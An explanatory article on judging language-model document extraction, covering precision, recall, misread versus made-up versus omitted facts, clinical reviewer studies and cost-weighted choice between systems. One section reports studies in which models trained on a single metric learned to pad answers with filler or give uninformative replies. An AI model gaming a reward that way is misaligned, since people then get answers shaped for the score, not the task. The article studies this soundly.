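# Precision or completeness: judging language-model document extraction before deployment

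## What precision and recall count in document extraction

Document extraction means finding a chosen set of facts in a document and presenting them as a structured list, a table or a short summary. The facts might be the diagnoses, drugs, doses and allergies in a patient's hospital record, or the parties, dates and termination terms in a contract. Older programs did this with hand-written rules or with statistical models trained for one type of document. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do it from a written instruction.

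Khang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *KIEval*, describe document extraction in offices, where software moves the contents of receipts and other scanned paperwork into databases. Clinicians encounter extraction in tools that summarise a patient's history. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes its use in a scoping review, a survey of the published evidence on a topic. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, processed 2.46 million scientific papers, far too many for anyone to check by hand. People who rely on output like this have to judge the system from a test on a sample. The test has to detect two kinds of error, because a system can state a fact that the document does not support or leave out a fact that the document contains.

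### From counts to scores

The usual scores, precision and recall, go back to the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of American evaluations in which competing programs filled in templates from the same texts. People prepared an answer key listing the facts that a perfect program would report, and a scorer compared each program's output with it. Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* set out the scoring for the 1991 round. It adapted the two measures from research on search systems, and described recall as a measure of completeness and precision as a measure of accuracy.

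Both measures rest on three counts. A true positive (TP) is a reported fact that is right. A false positive (FP), or wrong fact, is a reported fact that the document does not support. A false negative (FN), or missed fact, is a wanted fact that the document contains and the output lacks. (Correctly reporting nothing where there is nothing to report is a true negative. It enters none of the formulas below, and conventions for scoring blank fields differ.)

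$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the facts a system reported that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts it should have reported that it reported correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, weighted equally, and a variant called F-beta allows unequal weights.

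Suppose a patient's record holds 10 facts to extract. The system reports 8 and omits the other two. Seven of the 8 are right, and the eighth gives a drug's dose as 50 mg where the record has 5 mg. Precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. F1 is 77.8%.

A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a single fact. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal powder), includes a test on 20 hand-labelled articles whose answer key held 80 experiments. The language model extracted 77, of which 69 matched the key, so precision was 89.61% and recall 86.25%. Those figures count each experiment as one unit. For the individual non-empty fields inside each experiment, precision averaged 84.95% and recall 79.07%.

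### Misread, made-up and unwanted facts

People often equate precision with freedom from hallucination and recall with completeness. Cao and colleagues explicitly use precision to measure trustworthiness, penalising hallucinations and factual contradictions, and recall to measure completeness. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language software for clinical text, describes false negatives as "missed mentions" and false positives as "invented ones".

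A single misreading counts as both a wrong fact and a missed fact. In the 10-fact record, the system made nothing up. The record contains the drug and a dose for it, but the system misread the dose, and precision fell from 100% to 87.5%. Recall was 70% because the system missed three facts. It left two of them out entirely, and the third is the true dose. A reader who sees a filled-in dose field has no reason to think that anything is missing there.

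Varying what happens to the dose, while the other nine facts stay as they were, makes the double counting visible:

| Output | Reported | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose right | 8 | 8 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |
| Dose left out | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% | 82.4% |
| Dose misread | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 70% | 77.8% |
| Dose left out, and an allergy made up | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 70% | 77.8% |

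The last two rows have identical precision, recall and F1, even though a system that misreads a dose poses a different risk to a patient than one that omits the dose and fabricates an allergy.

Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, objected that precision and recall distinguish only two types of error when there are three: missing, spurious (a value where the key has none) and substituted. For the 1993 round they gave each its own rate. The misread dose then gives a substitution rate of 1/8 and an undergeneration (missing-value) rate of 2/10. The made-up allergy gives an overgeneration (spurious-value) rate of 1/8, an undergeneration rate of 3/10 and no substitutions. Khang and colleagues propose a similar scheme based on the corrections an office worker would have to make. Replacing a wrong value, typing in a missing one and deleting an extra one each take a single correction,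 yet F1 drops further for the replacement. Their score divides the number of correct values by that number plus the corrections needed. It gives 7/10 for the misread dose and 7/11 for the omission plus the fabrication.

Recall can also depend on how a misreading is counted. In the evaluation by Cao and colleagues, a language model acting as judge counts erroneous and omitted items separately, and recall is the number of correct items divided by the number of correct plus omitted items. If the judge counts the 50 mg dose only as an error, recall for the same output is 7/9, about 78%, rather than 70%.

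Part of the confusion is over the word "hallucination". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sets out a common division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add content the source does not support. In this usage the misread dose is an intrinsic hallucination, and "low precision means hallucination" is nearly true by definition. For diagnosing errors, it is more useful to reserve the word for wrong facts that the model made up rather than misread. A reviewer can find the right value for a misread fact by looking up the passage it came from, but a made-up fact has no such passage. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats hallucinations as only one class of precision error, which it defines as any claim that the patient's data do not substantiate.

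Made-up facts can be a minority of extraction errors. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 tool variants on extracting band gaps, an electronic property of materials, from 200 papers. The study labeled wrong records by cause, with up to two causes per record. Of roughly 1,580 labels, 265 (about 17%) were hallucinations. The largest group, 461, marked numbers that were in the source paper but were not band gaps, and another 394 marked band gaps attached to a material for which the source paper gave none. The models were weak by current standards (Llama 2 was among them), so the proportions may not hold for newer ones.

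The share of errors that are hallucinations also varies with the extraction method. In *ConstructCIE* (2026), a dataset of construction-accident reports, hallucination made up 87.4% of a small Llama model's errors under one extraction strategy and 28.8% under another. Conventional extraction models trained on the same task made no hallucination errors, but they still picked the wrong text or cut it in the wrong place. I would put more weight on that last result than on the percentages, because it shows that a system can have imperfect precision without hallucinating.

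Near-misses also made up most of the errors in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), where experts confirmed 59 errors in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 42.4% were shifted numerical thresholds, 23.7% were changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. The paper uses "hallucination" in the wide sense and labels all 59 errors "true hallucinations".

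A fact can also be true but unwanted. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a system about papers they had written themselves. One asked how diffractive optics are made and got an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist remarked, but it did not answer the question. An accurate but unrequested home town from the patient's record would be a similar case. The document supports it, but a scorer who works strictly from the answer key will find no match and count it as a false positive. Precision measured against the document therefore differs slightly from precision measured against the key, and the difference matters once someone starts optimising for a score.

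### How a system can game each measure

A system that reports only its highest-confidence fact, such as the patient's date of birth, has perfect precision if that fact is right, but its recall on the 10-fact record is 10%. A system that returns every statement in the record has perfect recall. If the record has 200 statements and ten are wanted, the system's precision against the key is 5%. Its precision against the document is still 100% because the record supports every statement, so checking only whether reported facts are supported does not detect padding.

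Scored against the key, the single fact has an F1 of 18% and the full dump has an F1 under 10%. Both extremes score low because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Chinchor and Sundheim wanted this behaviour. A system with 50% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 50%, while one with 80% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 32%, although both pairs average 50%.

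Training a model on one measure can produce the same result without any cheating by the vendor. The available experiments tested free-form answers, not extraction, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a reward for covering the items on a checklist, which is a recall measure. Recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7%. Precision, which they defined as requiring each sentence to be both correct and necessary, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the average answer became nearly four times as long. F1 barely moved, from 26.3% to 26.4%, so an evaluator who looked only at F1 would have missed these changes. A stronger model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

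Rewarding precision can produce the opposite fault. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to minimise errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Padding can also raise precision if answers are scored only on truth. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training a model on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls supported but irrelevant statements filler claims, and found them in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answered at length.

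### Where missed facts go missing

Recall is also ambiguous because the items to be found can be documents or facts. Many patient records are too long or too expensive to give to a model whole, so the system first searches the record and passes only the results to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An evaluator can measure the recall of that search as the share of relevant notes it returned or as the share of wanted facts that the returned notes contain.

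Document recall and fact-level recall can differ widely. Suppose five notes mention a penicillin allergy and one other note records that a doctor halved a dose. A search that returns the five allergy notes has a document recall of 83% but misses the dose change. A search that returns one allergy note and the dose note finds both facts, even though its document recall is only 33%. Roberts and colleagues consider fact-level recall more medically informative, though researchers who study search prefer to count documents.

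They also distinguish two sources of omission. In a retrieval miss, the passage containing the fact never reaches the model. In a generation miss, the model receives the passage but omits the fact. Ning and colleagues tested retrieval on a paper whose 179th sentence gives the band gap of zinc oxide as 3.4 eV. They gave their retrieval systems 37 versions of the text, ranging from ten sentences around that point to the whole article. As the text grew, irrelevant passages could outrank the one with the value, so the value could drop out of the results and later return.

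Many of the experiments missing from the *HUGO-CS* test had results only in figures, which the text pipeline could not read. When diagnosing errors, these omissions belong with retrieval misses, because the model had no chance to report them.

When a system misses information, its output rarely shows whether the information never reached the model or the model failed to use it. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one system answered that a paper did not provide specific numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. Identifying the cause requires a record of what the search returned, and the researchers chose an open-source system partly so that they could inspect each component.

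With such a record, an evaluator can split recall into two factors. Say that one of the two facts absent from the 10-fact output was in a scanned letter that the search never returned, and that the model received the passage for the other and left it out. Nine of the ten facts reached the model, which reported seven of them correctly:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} = 70\%$$

With the same search, a perfect model could raise recall to at most 90%. Perfecting the search instead would raise it to about 78%, if the model still reported facts correctly at the same rate.

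## The dispute over which error is worse

In the 10-fact record, the system misread one dose and left out two facts. Anyone choosing between a system that tends to misread facts and one that tends to omit them has to judge which error does more harm. Public discussion of AI errors in medicine is mostly about hallucination. In July 2026, Roberts and colleagues, five researchers in medical informatics, argued that clinicians and developers should pay more attention to omissions. Their argument depends much more on how people catch each error than on how much harm each one does.

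### The case for recall

A tool that summarises a patient's history can link each claim to the note it came from. If the summary gives a dose as 50 mg, a doctor can open the link, read 5 mg and correct it. Roberts and colleagues describe these links as the generally accepted remedy for hallucinations, imperfect but workable. Links don't help with an omitted fact, because the summary contains no claim to attach one to. To find the omission, the doctor has to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Roberts and colleagues conclude that omissions will usually go unnoticed, and that doctors will make decisions without the missing facts. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the similar point that a reader has to recognise what is absent to spot an omission.

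Some omissions even pass a link check. If a summary reports last year's kidney result and misses last week's, a doctor who opens the link will find the old result as stated. Roberts and colleagues count this as a recall error because the tool failed to report the most recent information.

Roberts and colleagues also expect the imbalance to grow, because language models have improved quickly while the search engines that select what a model reads have improved slowly. Their example is TREC-COVID, a 2020 contest in searching coronavirus research, where a basic search system from the 1960s won the first round. This forecast is weaker than the argument about links, because newer methods were clearly ahead by the third round, once developers had data for tuning. Roberts and colleagues also grant that models able to read longer inputs will omit less, since the search step can pass on more of the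 record, but they reply that patient records are also getting longer as hospitals exchange more data.

They cite interviews from Roberts's ongoing study to show that clinicians overlook omissions. All 8 clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had given serious thought to omissions until the interviewer asked. All 8 then agreed that omissions were a significant concern. That agreement is less informative than their earlier lack of attention to omissions, because people readily agree with an interviewer who has just described a problem to them.

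Clinicians looking at real output seem to react differently. In a study by Kahl and colleagues, 10 physicians gave free-text feedback on 147 AI summaries of patient charts, mentioning omissions 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. The two studies are compatible, since a doctor asked about AI in general may name the most publicized error but notice a gap when reading an actual chart summary. The feedback shows that readers catch some omissions, but nobody knows how many they missed.

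Roberts and colleagues admit that they know of no large-scale study of the harm that recall errors cause in clinical AI tools, which is the largest gap in their case. They explain that such a study is difficult because recall itself is hard to measure. The explanation is fair, but it leaves the claim that omissions will be "the limiting factor" supported only by the argument that omissions are hard to detect, and errors that are hard to detect can still be rare or harmless.

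### The case for precision

Several people have made arguments that favor precision, though most did not set out to rank the two errors. One argument is that people act on false entries. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) on AI-drafted notes gives the examples of an aspirin prescription that should not be there, diabetes that the patient does not have, and a subtly wrong metformin dose. Any of these could change a patient's treatment. On this view, an omission leaves the doctor no worse off than having no tool, but that is true only if the doctor still looks in the record.

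The same commentary warns that doctors who receive clean, confident drafts every day may begin to skim them. Dr. Ashoo, a clinician quoted by epocrates, a medical reference service, compares AI to a colleague who was "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt". When a false entry is written as confidently as the true ones, its style gives the reader no reason to check it.

False entries can also spread. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Two of the three wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Once a clinician signs such a note, the invented examination is part of the patient's record. A tool that later summarises the record will report the examination and link to the signed note. A reviewer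 who opens the link will find that the note supports the claim, so the claim will count as correct when precision is measured against the record.

This gives the precision side a good answer to the argument about links, because a link only shows that an earlier document contains the claim. It also makes the signing of AI drafts important. Hospitals are already using such drafts, including the Dutch academic hospital described in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026).

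An omission from a summary usually does less lasting damage, because the passage stays in the original record and a later search may find it. Scribes are an exception because, if nobody keeps the recording, a fact missing from the note may survive only in the memories of the people who were in the room.

A related argument is that a reader who knows the output is partial can go back to the source, and that the missing passages may contain little that is new. Its clearest advocate is Roitblat (2021), who writes in *FOMO* about lawsuits in the United States, where each side must search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. Roitblat argues in effect for judging that search by the share of relevant facts it finds instead of the share of relevant documents, since other documents may repeat the information in the ones it misses. This is a reason to tolerate some omissions, but it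 does not show that wrong facts are worse than missing ones.

How well the argument applies to medicine depends on how often medical records repeat the same fact. Of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in clinical notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Among critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, the share was 51.6%. Repetition is probably higher across a patient's many notes, but about half of those critical details appeared only once in the note, so a tool that skipped that sentence would lose the fact.

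The last argument concerns reviewers' time. Roberts and colleagues say that clinicians do not generally complain about AI tools producing too much. The interviews in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* contradict this. One clinician called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and others described cutting repetition and low-yield detail so that colleagues and patients could read the notes. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports similar findings from a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations. AI-drafted replies often ran too long and relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, which physicians had to catch before sending. The drafts also skipped follow-up questions, so they left out useful material as well as including bad material. Removing bad material adds to the total work of using a system,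 and a tired reviewer is presumably worse at spotting either kind of error.

Some developers have built the preference for precision into their tools. Fox and colleagues reproduce the instructions for a model judge already in use that reads a consultation transcript and a note, then decides whether to flag the note. The instructions include the sentence "Omissions are NOT errors." A clinic that relied on this judge alone would learn almost nothing about recall.

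Evidence on severity does not settle which error is worse. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) classed about 44% of hallucinations in AI-written clinical summaries as major, against about 17% of omissions. That favours precision, at least per error. *RadMatch* (2026), a test of methods for grading radiology reports, suggests the opposite. Its designers planted errors that they intended to be clinically significant, and four board-certified radiologists then read the reports without knowing where the errors were. The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they recorded to be insignificant. An extra finding in a scan report is often benign, whereas a made-up drug in a summary may not be, so the severity of a wrong fact seems to depend heavily on the type of document.

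### Do reviewers catch wrong facts more easily?

The case for recall assumes that reviewers are better at catching wrong facts than omissions. An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, bears directly on this assumption. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained planted factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the physicians fixed each one before "sending" the reply.

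On average, a physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one of the 20 fixed all four. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and they sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

Fox and colleagues went back to the original paper and report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They conclude that human reviewers miss omissions, but not disproportionately, and they call the comparison only indicative. That caution is justified, because with 20 physicians an observed catch rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%, and four planted errors are too few to represent two classes of error.

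The task also made omissions easier to find than they would be in document extraction. A physician reading a patient's short message can tell from medical training that the reply should mention urgent care, but can't know from training that page 212 of an unfamiliar patient's record mentions a penicillin reaction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers miss most wrong facts than that they would find omissions in long records as easily as they did in this task.

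In a trial released in October 2026, researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had AI drafts, and clinicians edited 48 of these before signing. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%), but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%).

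Both kinds of mistake lower precision, and with 22 of each, chance probably doesn't explain a gap that wide. An invented symptom may clash with what the clinician remembers of the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation tends to read naturally. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either could appear in a plausible sentence. A clinician could have checked each expansion, like any misread fact, against the original notes, but would first have needed a reason to look. So reviewers in this trial were good at removing made-up facts but poor at correcting misread ones.

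Yesil gives no figures for omissions, so the trial cannot show which error reviewers catch more often. The evaluators rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, which is reassuring, but a single-centre trial of this size could easily miss a rare serious error.

A few other studies measured how well people find omissions when they have help or an easier task. *CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, includes a study of three clinicians reviewing medical summaries. Fox and colleagues cite its finding that clinicians with the source document beside them identified 50.4% of the omissions, and treat this as an optimistic upper bound. They also cite a study of twelve radiologists looking for missing words, which a reader can often detect from the sentence itself. The radiologists caught between 42% and 92%, with a mean of 61.8%. Roberts and colleagues call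 rereading the full record the only complete solution, but the clinicians in *CARE* missed about half of the omissions even with the source beside them. If that rate is typical, it strengthens the case for recall.

Review can even create omissions. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked through 50 patient cases, and independent physicians rated the resulting discharge notes from 1 to 5. For completeness, unedited AI drafts scored 4.34, physician-edited drafts 4.23, and notes written by hand 4.03. The drop after editing is small, but it fits with the interviews in which clinicians described trimming wordy drafts, since heavy cutting sometimes removes important details.

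The evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than additions is much stronger for language models than for people. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewing answer keys caught 71–86% of planted additions but only 10–15% of planted omissions. People may share this weakness to some degree, but the human studies are too small and too varied to establish it.

### How often readers open the source links

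A link helps only if someone opens it, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge "low verification rates". *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of general-purpose chatbots hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still satisfied with the answers, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

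Those users were not doctors with a patient's safety at stake. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* followed physicians writing summaries of complex patient cases with software that linked to the underlying notes. Over 87 chart reviews, they opened 252 links, an average of 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one case and 0.9 for another, so the amount of checking varied widely by patient. The physicians may have opened some links to learn more about the patient rather than to verify anything.

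Clinicians describe their own habits more favourably. In *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, a survey by the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer, 77% said they verify AI output. Many do so by consulting databases such as UpToDate, which the publisher sells. This kind of checking would miss many extraction errors, because a medical database can confirm that 50 mg is a normal dose of a drug but not that a particular patient takes 50 mg.

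If each of the eight facts reported from the 10-fact record has a link, a reader who opens one at random has a one in eight chance of finding the misread dose. That is little protection, but it is better than the near-zero chance of finding the two omitted facts from the links alone.

The argument about links still holds, though more for organisations than for individual readers. A hospital could require staff to open all eight links, and it could estimate the cost in advance. For omissions, the only similar instruction it could give is to read the record. Wrong facts therefore have the advantage that an organisation can pay to have them checked, but most of that advantage disappears if nobody pays.

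### Who reviews, what they can see and who bears the harm

A doctor who conducted a consultation can check the AI's note against memory. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed drafts from their own clinic visits and reported accidental omissions more often than hallucinations, so they could detect at least some omissions. The clinicians in the paediatric trial could also rely on memory when they removed unsupported additions. A specialist reading a summary of a new patient's twenty-year history has no such memory. The argument made by Roberts and colleagues is therefore strongest for that specialist and weaker for doctors reviewing notes from AI scribes.

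The output format also affects which error is easier to notice. In a free-text summary, nothing shows that an allergy was left out. In a table with a dose column, a missing dose leaves an empty cell, so a reviewer can look up that value, but a wrong dose looks like a correct entry. Omissions may therefore be easier to notice than wrong values when a system extracts into fixed fields, which reverses the usual argument for recall. This does not apply when a whole row is missing, such as a drug the system never listed, because the table shows no gap.

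*Noise over Fear of Missing Out* (Schleith, Hristozova and colleagues, 2021) found that legal professionals using AI to help review documents preferred seeing "too much" to "too little". A possible reason is that reviewers can easily discard surplus output when they have the document open in front of them. The clinicians who complained of wordy drafts, by contrast, were preparing a note for other people to read and had to remove the surplus themselves. The legal study recorded what reviewers preferred, which doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes with noisier output. It also predates current language models, whose surplus can include fluent false statements as well as irrelevant passages.

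When a program extracts facts from millions of papers straight into a database and nobody reviews the output, readers will catch few errors of either kind, so it hardly matters how easily a person could have caught them. Which error is worse then depends on how often each one happens and how much damage it does when the database is used for its intended purpose.

The people who choose the system may not be the ones its errors hurt. This conflict is especially easy to see in American litigation, because the party that searches the files pays for the search and the opposing party loses whatever the search misses. A paper published by EDRM, an organisation for electronic-disclosure professionals, gives the searching side's view. It describes a case with over 2 terabytes of data and a recall target of 75%, in which software set aside more than 7 million documents that no person read. It argues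 that narrower requests would cut the burden with little or no harm to the other side. Buchanan, Forrest and Webber, in *FOMO and eDiscovery A Receiving Party’s Perspective and Response*, write for the side that receives the documents. They accept that documents overlap, but dispute Roitblat's assumptions and calculations, and conclude that in most moderately complex cases such a search probably misses notable facts.

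Hospitals face a similar conflict, but there is less argument about it. The doctor saves time by not reading the full record, while the patient bears most of the harm if the summary leaves out an allergy. Patients have no opposing counsel to demand a higher recall target when the hospital chooses the tool.

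## Turning unequal costs into a choice between systems

Choosing between two systems becomes arithmetic once somebody has put a price on each kind of error. Let $w$ be the harm done by one wrong fact and $m$ the harm done by one missed fact:

$$\text{Total harm} = w \cdot FP + m \cdot FN$$

The unit could be money, staff hours or anything else that applies to both errors. The choice doesn't change which system does less harm, because $m$ and $w$ affect that only through the cost ratio $m/w$. A cost ratio of 3 means that one missed fact is as bad as three wrong ones.

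### A worked comparison

Suppose a set of test documents contains 100 facts that the systems should extract. System A is cautious, while System B reports many more facts. Neither system misreads anything, so every error is either an added fact or an omitted one.

| System | Reported | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 2 | 22 | 97.5% | 78% | 86.7% |
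| B | 115 | 95 | 20 | 5 | 82.6% | 95% | 88.4% |

System A causes $2w + 22m$ of harm and system B causes $20w + 5m$. Replacing A with B adds 18 wrong facts and recovers 17 missed ones, so B is better only if $17m$ exceeds $18w$, which means a missed fact must do more than about 1.06 times as much harm as a wrong one.

Nobody needs an exact cost ratio to use this result. If a pharmacist thinks a missed fact is three times as bad as a wrong one and a physician thinks it is ten times as bad, both should choose B. They would have to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 1.06. *DATUM* (2026), which presents a system for spatial reasoning with language models, handles unknown costs similarly by plotting each method's expected cost as the cost of a missed error rises from 1 to 200 times that of a manual review. One method had the lowest expected cost across almost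 all of that range, so the exact ratio hardly mattered.

A test with 100 wanted facts gives only a rough estimate of the break-even ratio. If A had missed 19 facts and B had missed 8, as could easily happen by chance, the ratio would have been 1.64. An organisation whose cost ratio is anywhere near the break-even ratio should treat the two systems as roughly tied.

The formula also treats a misread dose as two errors, a false dose and a missing one, so it gives a misreading a weight of $w + m$. This is reasonable if the false dose causes harm and the absence of the true dose causes further harm. An evaluator who thinks misreadings are much worse or much milder than that can count them separately and give them their own weight.

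### How review changes the answer

The dispute over which error is worse was largely about what reviewers catch, and the formula can include this. Let $c_w$ be the share of wrong facts that reviewers catch and correct, and $c_m$ the share of missed facts:

$$\text{Remaining harm} = (1-c_w) \cdot w \cdot FP + (1-c_m) \cdot m \cdot FN$$

If an organisation considers wrong facts twice as bad as missed ones, $m$ is half of $w$. Without review, A causes $13w$ of harm and B causes $22.5w$, so A is clearly better. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong facts and 10% of missed ones, A's harm falls only to $10.3w$, because most of its errors are omissions, which reviewers rarely catch. B's harm falls to $6.25w$. The organisation should then choose B, even though it still considers wrong facts twice as bad.

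| What reviewers catch | Harm from A | Harm from B | B is better above a cost ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2w + 22m$ | $20w + 5m$ | 1.06 |
| 80% of wrong facts, 10% of missed | $0.4w + 19.8m$ | $4w + 4.5m$ | 0.24 |
| 50% of each | $w + 11m$ | $10w + 2.5m$ | 1.06 |
| 10% of wrong facts, 80% of missed | $1.8w + 4.4m$ | $18w + m$ | 4.76 |

Review multiplies the break-even ratio by $(1-c_w)/(1-c_m)$. If reviewers catch both kinds of error equally often, this fraction is 1 and the break-even stays at 1.06, however good the reviewers are. The choice between A and B therefore depends more on any difference between the two catch rates than on the overall catch rate. The last row of the table might describe people checking fixed fields, where omissions can be easier to notice.

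The 80% catch rate fits the unsupported additions in the paediatric discharge trial, but not the wrongly expanded abbreviations, for which the rate was 27%. With that rate, and a 10% catch rate for missed facts, the break-even ratio is 0.86, and the organisation should go back to system A.

Review also costs money. Let $r$ be the cost of checking one reported fact. The organisation can use A without review for $13w$, A with review for $10.3w + 80r$, or B with review for $6.25w + 115r$. B with review is cheapest while $r$ is below about 6% of $w$, and A without review is cheapest above that. If a wrong fact does as much harm as losing an hour of staff time, the limit is about three and a half minutes per check. Reviewing A's output is never the cheapest option here, because the output contains only two wrong facts for reviewers to find.

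Reviewers don't have to check everything, of course. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for deciding which fields of an invoice or bank statement a person should look at. Suppose a field has probability $q$ of being right and probability $e$ of still being wrong after a review. In the notation used here, review is worth its cost when

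$$q < 1 - e - \frac{r}{w}$$

If a check costs 5% of the harm from an error and 2% of reviewed fields stay wrong, people should check every field that is less than 93% likely to be right. For a field where an error does ten times as much harm and a check costs the same, the cut-off rises to 97.5%. A single confidence cut-off for a whole document will therefore send too many unimportant fields to reviewers or too few important ones. The rule applies only to values the system reported, so it won't catch a drug the system left out.

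### When to report an uncertain fact

The same two prices determine how a system should behave when it is unsure. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a system has found a possible allergy and there is a probability $p$ that it is right. Reporting the allergy has an expected harm of $(1-p)w$, and leaving it out has an expected harm of $pm$. Reporting is better when $(1-p)w < pm$, or

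$$p > \frac{w}{w+m}$$

If a wrong fact and a missed fact are equally bad, the system should report anything that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong fact is twice as bad as a missed one, the system should report only facts that are more than 67% likely to be right. If a missed fact is nine times as bad as a wrong one, that threshold drops to 10%.

Review also changes this threshold. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong facts and 10% of missed ones, the remaining harms are $0.2w$ and $0.9m$. For an organisation that considers wrong facts twice as bad as missed ones, the threshold falls from 67% to 31%. A developer therefore needs to know whether anyone will review the output to set the threshold correctly.

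The derivation assumes that a wrong candidate is an addition. If the candidate is instead a doubtful reading of a dose that the record certainly contains, leaving it out always costs $m$, and reporting it wrongly costs $w + m$ if a misreading counts as both an addition and an omission. The threshold is then the same. But if a misreading costs only $w$, and $m$ is half of $w$, the threshold drops from 67% to 50%.

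An evaluator can also work out someone's cost ratio from the threshold they choose. Most doctors would struggle to say how many wrong allergies are as bad as one missed allergy, but they may find it easier to say how sure a system should be before it lists an allergy. A doctor who answers 20% implies a cost ratio of 4, because $(1-0.2)/0.2 = 4$. Researchers use the same relationship in net benefit, a measure for evaluating clinical prediction models. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, net benefit values a correct decision about a patient who has the condition at 1 and a correct decision about one who doesn't at $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the risk at which a doctor would act.

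### Penalties for wrong answers

Anyone designing a test can build this trade-off into the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its probability of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the 75% penalty as 2, and a 2026 follow-up has the correct figure.)

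Setting $t$ equal to $w/(w+m)$ makes the penalty $w/m$, the inverse of the cost ratio. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses one point, while a mistake loses that point and the penalty. A wrong answer therefore counts as both a wrong fact and a missed one, as a misreading does in precision and recall.

System A scores 78 with no penalty, 76 with a penalty of 1 and 72 with a penalty of 3. System B scores 95, 75 and 35 under the same conditions. B would be far ahead on a benchmark without a penalty and far behind on one with a target of 75%.

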